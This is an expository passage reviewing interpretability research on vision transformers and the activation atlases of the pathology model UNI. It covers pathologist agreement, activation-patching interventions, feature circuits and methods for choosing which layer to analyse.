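The other methods compare the generated image with real images of each class. LPIPS passes both images through a network and compares their features at several layers, position by position. The researchers tried it with AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and with three pathology models, including UNI. DreamSim computes one vector per image from three general-purpose vision models and compares images by the angle between their vectors. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgements of how similar everyday images are.

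Both methods worked better when they gave a picture the label of its most similar real image than when they used distances to a whole class. This makes sense if images within a class vary widely, because a picture of an unusual growth pattern may closely resemble a few tumour images but differ from most.

On the tissue atlas, DreamSim agreed with the pathologists more than LPIPS did, although its agreement varied more between pathologists. On the cancer atlases, LPIPS with the pathology model Prov-GigaPath was among the best methods, but the ranking changed with the set of cancers. When adenocarcinomas had separate labels, all the methods agreed poorly with the readers. LPIPS probably has a weakness with tissue images because it compares features at matching positions. The measured difference between two images of muscle can be large just because their fibres lie in different places.

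Mahalanobis distance failed almost completely, with near-zero agreement whichever pathology model supplied the features. It measures how far a picture's feature vector $P$ lies from a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\sqrt{(P-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(P-\mu)} .$$

The matrix rescales each direction by how much the class normally varies in it. The method assigned nearly all cells to a few classes. Gustav and colleagues suggest that real classes are too varied to fit the single bell-shaped cloud that the formula assumes.

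Artefacts in the pictures could produce the same failure. Suppose every generated picture is shifted by 1 unit in a direction where real images hardly vary. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1 for muscle and 0.2 for stroma, the shift adds 100 to the squared distance from muscle but 25 to the squared distance from stroma. Over many such directions, these additions would favour the class with the widest spread, whatever the picture shows.

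### Predicting how a unit responds

When four pathologists call a generated image "muscle", the image resembles a tissue they know, but they may still be unable to use it to predict how the model will respond to a new image. Researchers have tested this kind of prediction for single units, mostly in convolutional networks.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were generated images and 92% when they were real photographs. Without examples, they were close to chance (50%). They answered almost four seconds faster when the examples were photographs. Participants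 with experience of convolutional networks did no better than the others.

In a second experiment, some participants saw only one strongly activating image. Their accuracy was 65% with a generated image and 73% with a photograph. An atlas also shows only one image per cell, so these lower figures may be more relevant.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that generated pictures helped people a little in judging what causes a unit to activate, but had no clear advantage over other kinds of examples. Generated pictures could have an advantage over photographs because an optimised picture should contain only what matters to the unit. Dog eyes, for example, nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. In the study, participants saw two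 copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right about 68% of the time with generated pictures, 66% to 67% with other kinds of examples, and 60% with no examples.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first kind of test to nine models, including two vision transformers. Photographs were more helpful than generated pictures in all seven convolutional models. The study did not make this comparison for the two transformers because researchers had not settled on a method of generating pictures for them. It then made the task slightly harder for two ResNets by choosing new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. With generated pictures, accuracy fell almost to chance. The generated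 pictures seem to show what a unit responds to most strongly but little about its ordinary behaviour.

The absolute scores in this test are probably too high, since people in Colin and colleagues' control experiment beat chance even with uninformative examples. This matters less when comparing photographs with generated pictures of the same units.

Geirhos and colleagues found that InceptionV1 processes optimised pictures differently from photographs in most of its layers, which they suggest may explain the advantage of photographs. They also proved that extreme images can't guarantee good predictions, but people's guesses can still be right for particular units, so the theorem is consistent with the above-chance results.

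### Newer pictures and transformers

Better methods have narrowed the gap, at least for convolutional networks. Görgün and colleagues repeated the prediction test on a ResNet50 with 42 people. For neurons inside the network, accuracy was 95% with VITAL pictures, 89% with MACO and 87% with the standard Fourier method. The test covered only nine such neurons and had no condition with real photographs, so it can't show whether VITAL pictures are as good.

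The same team also had people describe pictures of ImageNet classes in their own words, which is harder than choosing from a list. A text model measured how close each description was to the correct class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. The pathologists' task was easier because they chose from nine options, and a reader who knows the options can identify fat from large empty spaces alone. Without the list, their answers might have revealed more of the differences between the generated pictures and real tissue.

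There is less direct evidence for transformers. Fel and colleagues included a ViT in their test and found that standard Fourier pictures did not help significantly, but they tested only units in the output layer. Colin and colleagues tested six transformers but showed generated pictures, photographs and heatmaps together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the generated pictures.

Their comparison of six models helps interpret the gap between UNI's classification accuracy and the pathologists' agreement. A model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well people understood its features. People did better with models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions, and this locality correlated strongly with their ability to point to where a feature is active (a rank correlation of 0.91). With only six models, some of the correlations could change if one more were added.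 Still, a model can evidently be accurate without having features that people find easy to read. A class token has no location in the image, so its atlas pictures lack the spatial cue that seems to help.

None of these experiments tested atlas cells, but a comparable experiment would be simple to run. One group of pathologists would see the generated image for an atlas cell, and another group would see a few real images from that cell. Both groups would then choose which of two new images belongs in it. If the real images led to better choices, the generated images would add little beyond a compact overview.

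### Checking features on real tissue

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) use no generated images in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. They study prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shape and arrangement of its glands. Their model is UNI2-h, a pathology transformer related to UNI. They take patch tokens from the 18th of its 24 blocks and average them so that each resulting vector covers about 32 micrometres of tissue. A sparse autoencoder then represents each vector with about 48 active features out of 2,048.

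To name the features, they used 812 small tissue samples on which three pathologists had each outlined patterns such as fused glands or solid groups of tumour cells. They trained the autoencoder further so that small sets of features predict what fraction of the pathologists marked a pattern at each spot, such as 2/3 if two of them did. This keeps disagreement that a majority label, like the one for atlas cells, would discard. They named 69 features after six patterns.

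The researchers then checked the named features on tissue from other sources. For cribriform glands, which have many small holes like a sieve, the score was 0.849 on biopsies from another hospital, meaning that a randomly chosen example with the pattern ranks above one without it about 85% of the time. For the most aggressive growth patterns, scores ranged from 0.846 to 0.919 when measured against annotations by up to six pathologists.

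These scores measure how well features locate a pattern in real tissue, so they can't be compared directly with kappas for generated pictures. The scores are stronger evidence that the model's activations contain something pathologists recognise, because a mistaken name would lead to wrong predictions on new images. But the readers' terms guided the training, and the other 1,979 features have no names. An atlas could in principle show a pattern that pathologists have never described, but a reader limited to nine tissue labels could only mark it as uncertain.

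## Tests that change images or activations

Pathologists may recognise muscle in an atlas cell even if the model identifies muscle in some other way. An atlas is built from recorded activations, so it shows what is present at a layer, but its class labels only estimate how this content affects the output. Researchers can measure the effect with an intervention, in which they change part of an image or an activation, run the rest of the model, and check whether the output changes.

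### Information without influence

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-block ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an empty background, which it learned to do perfectly. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed. Then, at one layer, they replaced the one-shape image's class token with the two-shape image's, a method called activation patching. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2 only when they did this in the final layers.

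In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from the patch tokens that covered a shape. Yet when Huang and Chang copied the token of a shape that was present in both images, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from such tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. The pattern held across 20 image pairs.

The middle-layer class token may have little influence because later attention steps add new information to it from the patch tokens, which in the one-shape image still show one shape. Its information would then be redundant but not necessarily unused. Either way, an atlas of class tokens, such as the one for layer 14 of UNI, could separate tissues clearly even if changing the class token at that layer barely affected the classification.

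### Pasting a baseball onto a whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* includes an intervention test based on its atlases. Carter and colleagues compared the class atlases for "grey whale" and "great white shark". On the shark side, they noticed a pattern that could be either the red stitching on a baseball or a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The pattern supported "baseball" more than any other class. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

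They also pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan to make the network choose "wok". The drop in the "frying pan" score was smaller than the drops they had seen with other patches. The comparison map had suggested a weaker effect, because the noodle pictures were near its middle, where the two classes' attributions differ little.

They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about 50% when the team chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image. If each corner succeeded independently 40% of the time, at least one would work on 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of images. The actual increase was much smaller, which suggests that success depends more on the photograph than on where the patch is.

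A patch can also change the label by covering part of the whale, so the team compared each patch with one of random noise. This controls for the effect of covering the whale but not for the effect of adding any conspicuous object. Pasting in objects that the atlas had not suggested would have shown how much the atlas contributed.

Carter and colleagues caution that not every pair of classes reveals such patches, that some pictures in the atlas suggest patches with little or no effect, and that they tested only one model. The 2 in 5 success rate therefore applies to selected patches, not to atlas cells in general. A pasted baseball also changes activations in every layer, so the test doesn't show that the effect passes through the cell that suggested the patch.

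*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) gives an idea of how common such effects are. Their program first generates artificial patches that fool a classifier, then searches 265,457 real images for ones the classifier represents similarly. It found working patches for all nine successful ImageNet examples they knew of, apparently including three from the atlas article. They also subtracted the share of images that the classifier already assigned to the target class without a patch.

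For each of 1,000 classes, the search targeted the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Even then, only 6.9% of the 50,000 selected patches worked on at least half of the images. Only one patch in 1,000 did so between clothing and traffic objects. The atlas examples also involved similar classes, such as two kinds of pan, so they probably overstate how well the method would work for an arbitrary pair.

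No one appears to have published an equivalent test for an atlas of a vision transformer. Gustav and colleagues describe their images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations, and they did not intervene on the model.

Pasting patches would also be harder to plan for a transformer, because attention moves information between positions. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes adding patches of an image back to a blank one and measuring how strongly a feature responds. Patches chosen by their estimated influence restored the response much better than the patches where the feature had been most active. A patch-token atlas therefore may not show which part of an image to change.

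### Circuits of features

Researchers have intervened on vision transformers to test descriptions other than atlases. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists several recent examples, including Vi-CD, a method that extracts circuits from vision transformers and uses them for steering. A circuit is a small part of a model that is supposed to account for a particular output.

Kim and colleagues built circuits from the sparse autoencoder features they had annotated by hand. They averaged each feature over all tokens, so a circuit shows what the model detects but not where. Starting at the last layer, they chose the features most important for a class, then the features in the previous layer that most affected those, and so on back to the first layer. One circuit for a Granny Smith apple contained mostly green-colour features in layers 0 to 5, round-shape features from layer 6, and a feature specific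 to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's class score the circuit reproduces by itself:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the score for the class minus the average score over all classes, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full set of features, and $\varnothing$ is a circuit with no features. If $m$ is 10 for $C$, 12 for $G$ and 2 for $\varnothing$, faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. Causality measures whether the links between the circuit's features are real. The researchers remove the circuit's features in one layer by setting them to their median values, then record the average percentage by which its features in later layers weaken.

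They tested circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Percent | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, feature circuits | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Faithfulness, neuron circuits | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Causality, feature circuits | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Causality, random features | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

These figures combine results for eleven circuit sizes, from no features to as many as the largest layer has. The 94.1% therefore does not measure how well a circuit small enough to read performs, such as the apple example with its three features per layer. An earlier circuit method, which the team reimplemented, scored as high or slightly higher on causality but only 56.3% on faithfulness for the supervised model. It found features that influence one another but missed many that matter to the class score.

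Much of the success came from correcting the gradients used to estimate importance, which are noisy in vision transformers. Without the correction, faithfulness on the supervised model was 74.2% for features and 26.3% for neurons. This matters for atlas labels because Gustav and colleagues' attribution formula uses the ordinary gradient. Averaging over a cell should reduce random noise but would not remove a systematic error.

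### Removing a misleading feature

Kim and colleagues also used circuits to find features that a model relies on for the wrong reason. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti, for example, so a model may treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. For each of seven classes with known problems of this kind, the team read the circuit of a single photograph, picked out the misleading feature by hand, and removed it. The features included bird feeders for "hummingbird", eucalyptus for "koala", and water jets for "fireboat".

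They then measured how well the model distinguished images of the class from images that contained only the misleading object. Removing one feature per class raised the score from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. This was about four-fifths of the gain from an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, which reached 0.917.

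The paper reports no comparison with removing a random feature from the same layer. Removing a random feature seems unlikely to produce such a specific improvement, but the comparison would have been easy to run. A similar removal test could also show whether InceptionV1 relies too much on the water that appears in its "fireboat" atlas.

### Rebuilding one layer from others

A transcoder is a small network that predicts an MLP's output from its input by way of a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such networks on two CLIP models with 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. The predicted MLP output at layer $j$ is

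$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W^{i\to j},$$

where $z_i$ is the list of active features at layer $i$ and $W^{i\to j}$ is a learned matrix.

Averaged over layers, the predictions explained between 85% and 95% of the variance, depending on the model, the images and the type of transcoder. In the case plotted in the main text, the middle layers were hardest to rebuild. However, each prediction includes the layer's own features, and for patch tokens these contributed most of the total, so the study doesn't show how well earlier layers alone could rebuild a later one. For the class token, the contributions came from many depths.

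Replacing the real MLPs with their predicted outputs tests whether the remaining error matters. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 in percent:

| MLP outputs replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 80.4 |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 62.1 | 80.4 |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 51.1 | 68.9 |

Errors in the patch tokens of early layers evidently build up. Transcoders without cross-layer links did about as well, and slightly better in the hardest case, so the links are more useful for describing the model than for imitating it. Accuracy alone can also miss changes in individual predictions. On CIFAR-100, replacing the class token's MLP outputs in all layers barely changed accuracy but changed 10.4% of the predicted labels.

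For the ablation, Chatzoudis and colleagues changed only the rebuilt output of the last MLP. For each image, they ranked the 12 layers by their share of that output. Leaving out the top layer's contribution reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four contributions left it at 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.7% with the first change and to 60.0% with the second. Neither change had much effect on COCO. The team didn't test leaving out a randomly chosen layer for comparison, so the results show that large contributions can matter but not how well the ranking identifies the important ones.

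### How to test an atlas cell

The same approach could test a cell of the UNI atlas. Let $v$ be the cell's average activation and $\mu$ the average over all images at that layer. The direction that sets the cell apart is

$$u=\frac{v-\mu}{\lVert v-\mu\rVert}.$$

Subtracting $\mu$ matters because all cell averages share a common part, which would otherwise make up much of the direction.

To remove the direction from an activation $h$ that belongs to the cell, a researcher would replace it with

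$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot u\big)\,u ,$$

which leaves it at the overall average along $u$ and unchanged in every other direction. To add the direction, the researcher would take images from other cells and add $v-\mu$, or a fraction of it, to their activations. In both cases, UNI's remaining blocks and the classifier then run as usual. If the cell's label is "muscle" and the label is right, removal should lower the muscle score and addition should raise it.

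In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes on a ViT-B/16 to predict how far away the surface in each patch is, then similarly removed the direction each probe used. At layer 8, this raised the probe's error by 83%, while removing any of ten random directions made almost no difference.

An atlas test would need to change two parts of this design. The first is the outcome measure, which should be the class score instead of the probe's error. A linear probe predicts $w\cdot h+b$. Removing the direction of $w$ from $h$ leaves an activation $h'$ with $w\cdot h'=0$, so the probe predicts $b$ for every patch, and its error will rise even if the model never uses depth. The class score avoids this problem because the rest of the model computes it.

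The random control also needs to change the activation by as much as the test does. Suppose an activation lies 20 units from the average, 10 of them along the cell's direction. In UNI's 1,024 dimensions, its component along a random direction is typically only about 20/√1,024, or 0.6 units. Removing 0.6 units would have less effect than removing 10, even if the cell's direction mattered no more to the model than any other. A fair control subtracts 10 units in a random direction. Since the model may be insensitive to directions that real images rarely produce, using the directions of other cells would make a stricter control.

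If a cell direction were no different from 99 random directions, it would have a 1% chance of producing the largest effect. Testing all 100 cells of the tissue atlas on 50 images each, with one cell direction and 99 controls for each image, would take 500,000 runs through UNI's later blocks. That is five times the number of images in the colorectal collection, so the test is feasible. Testing every cell on images not used to make the atlas would also avoid the selection in the 2019 patch test.

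In a transformer, layer normalisation can shrink differences in class scores even when the decision changes, so *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) measures the effect of removing circuits by the drop in accuracy. An atlas test should therefore record both the class score and accuracy. It could also check the attribution labels against measured changes in score. For example, if the gradient predicts that adding the muscle direction will raise the muscle score by 1.5 and the measured rise is 0.2, the linear estimate is poor for that cell.

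A sensible first step, before testing any cells, is to swap whole class tokens between muscle and tumour images at layer 14. If this leaves the classification unchanged, as it did in the middle layers of the counting model, removing a single direction will probably do little. The effect of a change can also fade in later layers. When Sanghavi replaced only the depth component of the patch tokens with that of another image, 76% of the effect remained one layer later for changes in the middle layers, but for changes in early layers it fell below 5% within two layers. If removing a cell's direction has no effect, the model may be recomputing the same information from the patch tokens, so the researcher should repeat the test with the patch tokens changed as well.

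## How researchers choose the layer

Gustav and colleagues made tissue atlases from all 24 layers of UNI but report pathologists' labels only for layer 14. Another layer would have given different images, and the pathologists might have agreed more or less about what they showed. Other researchers use other rules to choose a layer, which can lead to different choices for the same model.

### Layer 14 of UNI

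For each layer, Gustav and colleagues inspected the atlas, the t-SNE plot coloured by true tissue class, and a map showing which tissue each atlas cell's attribution favours. Early layers represented simple visual properties, and the tissues overlapped. In the middle layers, the tissues formed coherent and stable groups. Late layers gave more detailed pictures that looked more like real tissue, but the authors describe these layers as increasingly specialised and fragmented. They chose layer 14 to balance separability against over-specialisation, and used it for the cancer atlases too.

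Their supplementary figures number the layers from 0, so layer 14 is probably the fifteenth block, with nine blocks after it, not the fourteenth. Neighbouring blocks share much of their content, so the difference is probably small, but anyone reproducing the atlases should check the code.

The choice is reasonable for a first study, but the authors made it by eye and on one model. They give no measure of over-specialisation, so another team could look at the same 24 atlases and prefer layer 11 or layer 18. A "fragmented" layer is not necessarily worse, since a linear classifier on UNI's final layer still recognised the nine tissues well. Pathologists might even have agreed more about the pictures from late layers than about those from layer 14, because the late ones looked more like real tissue.

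Choosing a layer because its tissues look well separated also makes the study more likely to find good separation. Suppose all 24 layers separate the tissues equally well, but chance (such as t-SNE's random start) shifts each layer's apparent score independently, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking layer will then score about 1.95 above the true value on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because adjacent layers resemble each other and the authors were not looking only for the greatest separation. They also published the atlases of all 24 layers, so readers can judge the alternatives.

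Gustav and colleagues chose the layer using tissue images, then found that readers agreed less about cancer types than about tissues. Part of this drop could come from using a layer chosen for an easier task. Cancer types differ in finer details than fat and muscle do, so a later layer might suit them better. The researchers list layer selection as a limitation and call for systematic comparisons across layers.

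### Breaks between layers and tokens outside the loss

Vielhaben and colleagues chose layers by measuring where the representation changes. In three of their four models, the clusters changed most between layers 6 and 7 (numbered from 1). They therefore drew concept maps for layer 6, just before this change, and layer 11, the last layer of the second half. They measured the change without class labels, so this rule does not directly favour layers that separate the classes.

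A comparison of layers 6 and 11 also includes four layers of gradual change after the break. Comparing layers 6 and 7 would isolate the break. The supervised model's break comes between layers 9 and 10, well after layer 6. Using the same two layers for every model makes the maps easier to compare, but the same layer can then represent different stages of processing in different models.

*ViT-Split* (2025) locates a division differently, by comparing the features of a small DINOv2 model with those of versions trained further for segmentation and for object detection. The features diverge in the later layers, so the method treats the early layers as a shared feature extractor and the later ones as adapted to a task. An atlas of an early layer would show features the tasks share, while an atlas of a later layer would show features adapted to a particular task. UNI's weights were frozen, so finding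 such a division in it would require training additional copies.

Vielhaben and colleagues also left out the last block when they analysed patch tokens, because the training loss uses only the class token from that block. This is sensible for models trained that way, but it excludes only one layer. It would exclude none for UNI, whose training used both class and patch tokens.

### Choosing by a task score

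Many researchers choose the layer that does best at some task. Goldberg and colleagues chose the layer and detection threshold separately for each concept, using the pair that scored best on validation images, then reported the score on test images. "Car" and "person" could therefore be detected at different layers. An atlas shows all concepts at one layer, and the layer that is best on average may be poor for some of them.

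*Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) also selects layers by validation accuracy. The best were layer 14 of 33 for CLIP, 12 of 28 for SigLIP 2 and 17 of 25 for DINOv3. The DINOv3 model is a ViT-Large with 24 blocks, so the total of 25 presumably includes the input vectors. All three layers lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the model. This range may not hold for photographs or tissue images, because time series are very different from the images these models were trained on.

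Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 image models and 18 data sets, reading the activations at eight points in each block. They averaged the patch tokens and left out the class token.

Their results suggest that researchers should choose the layer and the point within the block together. The wide middle layer of the MLP, read after the nonlinear step, gave the best result for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and data set. The block output, which most researchers use, was best for only 5.9%. Choosing the best layer but always reading the block output achieved 31.9% of the possible gain over the final block output. Reading the MLP's middle layer in the last block achieved 41.9% without any search, and choosing the best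 layer to read it from raised this to 78.1%.

Odonnat and colleagues call the best possible choice an oracle, because finding it requires the test results. A model with 24 blocks and eight reading points per block offers 192 candidates, so some will look good by luck. For a DINOv2 model with 307 million parameters, average accuracy was 78.0% at the final block output, 79.3% with the fixed choice and 80.4% with the oracle. Choosing the layer on other images would probably gain less than the oracle's 2.4 points over the final block output. The team also picked the fixed rule after seeing these results, but luck should matter much less there because the same rule applies to all 270 combinations.

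The advice also depends on the token. In an earlier study of one supervised model, Odonnat and colleagues used the class token. On unfamiliar images, the MLP's middle layer did best in intermediate blocks, and its accuracy fell sharply in the final ones. In the later study, which used averaged patch tokens and more models, the last block was most often the best. The studies differ in other ways too, so the token may not explain the whole difference. Still, researchers building a class-token atlas should check a layer chosen from a patch-token study before using it.

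### Why the best layer moves

Different tasks can work best with different layers of the same model. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer image model to match images with text, much as CLIP does. They then connected one of three layers to a language model and trained it to answer questions and write captions. The table shows the scores, where higher is better (the captioning score can exceed 100).

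| Task | Layer 41 | Layer 47 | Layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents and charts | 65.5 | 65.9 | 56.6 |
| Captions | 112.8 | 115.7 | 116.7 |
| Questions about photographs | 75.4 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Questions about videos | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Average | 76.9 | 78.1 | 75.9 |

The team used layer 47, which has the best average. But its lead over layer 50 comes entirely from documents and charts. Without that row, layer 50 averages 82.3 and layer 47 averages 82.1. For captions alone, the last layer would have been the best choice.

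Bolya and colleagues also compared their model with DINOv2 and AIMv2, which was trained partly to write captions, using frozen features from many layers of each. Performance often peaked before the last layer, especially on tasks unlike the model's training task. The last layer of their own model was very poor at helping a language model locate objects, although some of its middle layers did this well.

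The best layer also depends on how the model is trained. The team tested a series of 24-layer models, adding one change at a time to the usual CLIP training. Two changes moved the best layer for object detection deeper into the network. One gradually increased the image size during training, and the other used an attention step to combine the final tokens. Together, all the changes raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points, while the last layer improved little after the early changes. In the finished model, the best layer was about six layers before the output.

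They then trained the 50-layer model further, together with a language model. After this training, the last layer performed best in every category they tested, including locating objects, which the additional training data did not cover. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the best layer, and further training can move useful information to the end of a model.

The best layer also depends on how unfamiliar the images are. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier. Across the 18 data sets, choosing a better layer and reading point could help more where the final layer did worse (a rank correlation of 0.87). On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells that was among the hardest, the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 model scored 4.8% at its final block output and 10.2% at the best layer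 and reading point.

DINOv2 learned from everyday images, so cells were unfamiliar to it, but UNI learned from tissue. The success of middle layers on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't imply that UNI's middle layers are the most useful for tissue, and it doesn't support choosing layer 14. If the pattern holds for UNI, probes for common tissue types should do well near the final layer. Layer 14 could still be a good choice for an atlas, since a readable overview and an accurate classifier are different goals.

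There is also no standard depth. In the nine language models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the best depth was always roughly 50% to 70%, and a fixed choice of 60% achieved 86% of the possible gain. Layer 14 of UNI is also at about 60%. But the image models had no common best range, and the last layer was most often the best.

### Choosing without labels

A researcher may not have labels, or may want to avoid them because the study tests whether classes separate. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) proposes a score for vision-language models, many of which always pass the same image layer to the language model. The score measures how diverse the image representations are at each layer, using a small set of images from the task. Layers with high diversity largely overlapped with those that performed well. For the model with a SigLIP image encoder, the best layer was always among a few that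 the score suggested.

The time-series study points the same way. Its best layers had the highest or second-highest intrinsic dimension.

Such scores help narrow the search, but a layer can score well for diversity that is irrelevant to the question. On tissue slides without colour normalisation, like those used for the cancer atlases, a layer might score well because it represents each hospital's stain differently. A researcher could reduce this problem by computing the score separately for each hospital, then look at atlases only for the highest-scoring layers.

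### Every layer, or several together

Some researchers avoid choosing a layer by analysing all of them. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled neurons in every layer of their models. Kim and colleagues annotated 200 features in each of 11 layers and showed that features were easier to interpret than neurons at every depth.

Specialist readers would need a lot of time to label every layer. One tissue atlas has up to 100 cells, so four pathologists would give up to 400 labels for one layer and up to 9,600 for all 24. Labelling 25 random cells from each of eight layers would take only 800 labels and would still show roughly how agreement changes with depth.

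Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, combine layers instead. Their method, LOES, adds layers one at a time. At each step it gives every remaining layer $\ell$ a score and picks the lowest:

$$\text{score}(\ell)=\text{Loss}_\ell+\alpha\,(1-\text{Iso}_\ell)+\gamma\,\text{Red}_\ell-\eta\,\text{Tri}_\ell .$$

Loss is the error of a linear model that predicts the errors left by the layers already chosen, using only what layer $\ell$ adds to those layers. Iso is high when the activations vary about equally in all directions. Red measures how much the layer repeats one already chosen, and Tri measures how spread out the class averages are. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each term. The team chose layers on 20% of the training data and measured accuracy on test images.

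The chosen layers differed by model and task. These are the picks for two data sets in models with 12 blocks, numbered from 0 and listed in the order LOES chose them:

| Model | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5, 6, 4 | 8, 9, 10 |
| MAE | 11, 10, 9 | not listed separately |
| DINOv2 | 11, 10, 7 | 11, 6, 7 |
| DeiT (supervised, with a teacher model) | 8, 9, 7 | 9, 10, 8 |
| ViT (supervised) | 10, 9, 8 | 10, 11, 9 |

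A small frozen DINOv2 recognised car models with 49.4% accuracy using the last layer alone. Joining the last three layers raised this only to 50.1%, but joining the three that LOES chose raised it to 60.1%. The gain therefore came from the choice of layers, not merely from having three times as many numbers. On some data sets there was little to gain, and DeiT's accuracy on one set of ImageNet photographs fell from 98.6% to 98.4%.

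Batra and colleagues suggest that models trained on larger and more varied data spread useful information over more layers, while models trained on ImageNet concentrate it at the end. CLIP and the MAE fit this idea. The others fit it less well, because LOES chose DINOv2's last layer first for both data sets and did not choose DeiT's last layer for either. The models also differ in training method, so data variety is only one possible explanation.

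An atlas could use several layers by joining their class tokens into one longer vector, but the result would be harder to interpret. Each picture would have to match activations at several depths, so a reader could not tell which layer had produced a given detail. Layers with larger values would also dominate the squared distance unless the researcher rescaled them. Separate atlases shown side by side seem more useful for interpretation, even if joined layers are better for classification.

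### Four criteria for the same six layers

The invented scores below show how reasonable criteria can lead to different choices of layer. They cover six layers of a 24-block model, with layers numbered from 1. Cluster quality is a silhouette score, reader agreement is Fleiss' kappa for atlas cells, and the intervention effect is how many points of accuracy the model loses when a researcher removes the cells' directions from the class token.

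| Layer | Cluster quality | Probe accuracy (%) | Reader agreement | Intervention effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 61 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 78 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 12 | **0.34** | 87 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 91 | **0.60** | 9 |
| 20 | 0.27 | **94** | 0.52 | 23 |
| 24 | 0.29 | 93 | 0.47 | **38** |

The best layer depends on the test used. It is layer 12 by cluster quality, 16 by readers' judgments, 20 by the probe and 24 by the intervention. The tissues form the clearest groups at layer 12, but a probe can extract more information from later layers. That information is easiest to extract at layer 20, where people find it harder to agree on the pictures.

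Choosing a layer by its intervention effect favours late layers, where few or no blocks remain to restore the lost information from the patch tokens. A large effect at layer 24 may therefore reveal little about how the model recognises tissue. Comparing each effect with that of an equally large random change at the same layer would reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

If a researcher averages the criteria, the choice of layer still depends on which criteria the researcher includes and how much weight each one gets. Suppose the researcher rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, then averages all four. Layer 24 has the highest average at 0.86, ahead of layer 20 at 0.78 and layer 16 at 0.75. Without the intervention column, layer 16 is highest at 0.93 and layer 24 is fourth at 0.81. The balance between goals that led to layer 14 depends on the same choices.

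Small differences may also be noise. If each kappa has a standard error of 0.05, researchers can't reliably rank layers 12 and 16. If the true agreement were 0.55 at all six layers, with independent errors of that size, the highest of the six kappas would still average about 0.61. A researcher who honestly reported that number would overstate the agreement by about 0.06. Measuring agreement again on new pictures from the chosen layer would bring the expected value back to 0.55.

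### A procedure for an atlas

A researcher should start with the question, because it determines the criterion for choosing a layer. If the question is whether pathologists can recognise what UNI represents, reader agreement is the natural choice, ideally together with accuracy, because readers can agree and be wrong. If the question is where the model holds information that a simple classifier can use, a probe is better. Finding out what the model relies on requires interventions. An atlas meant only for browsing can use a looser criterion, but the researcher should then avoid drawing conclusions from how well separated the atlas looks.

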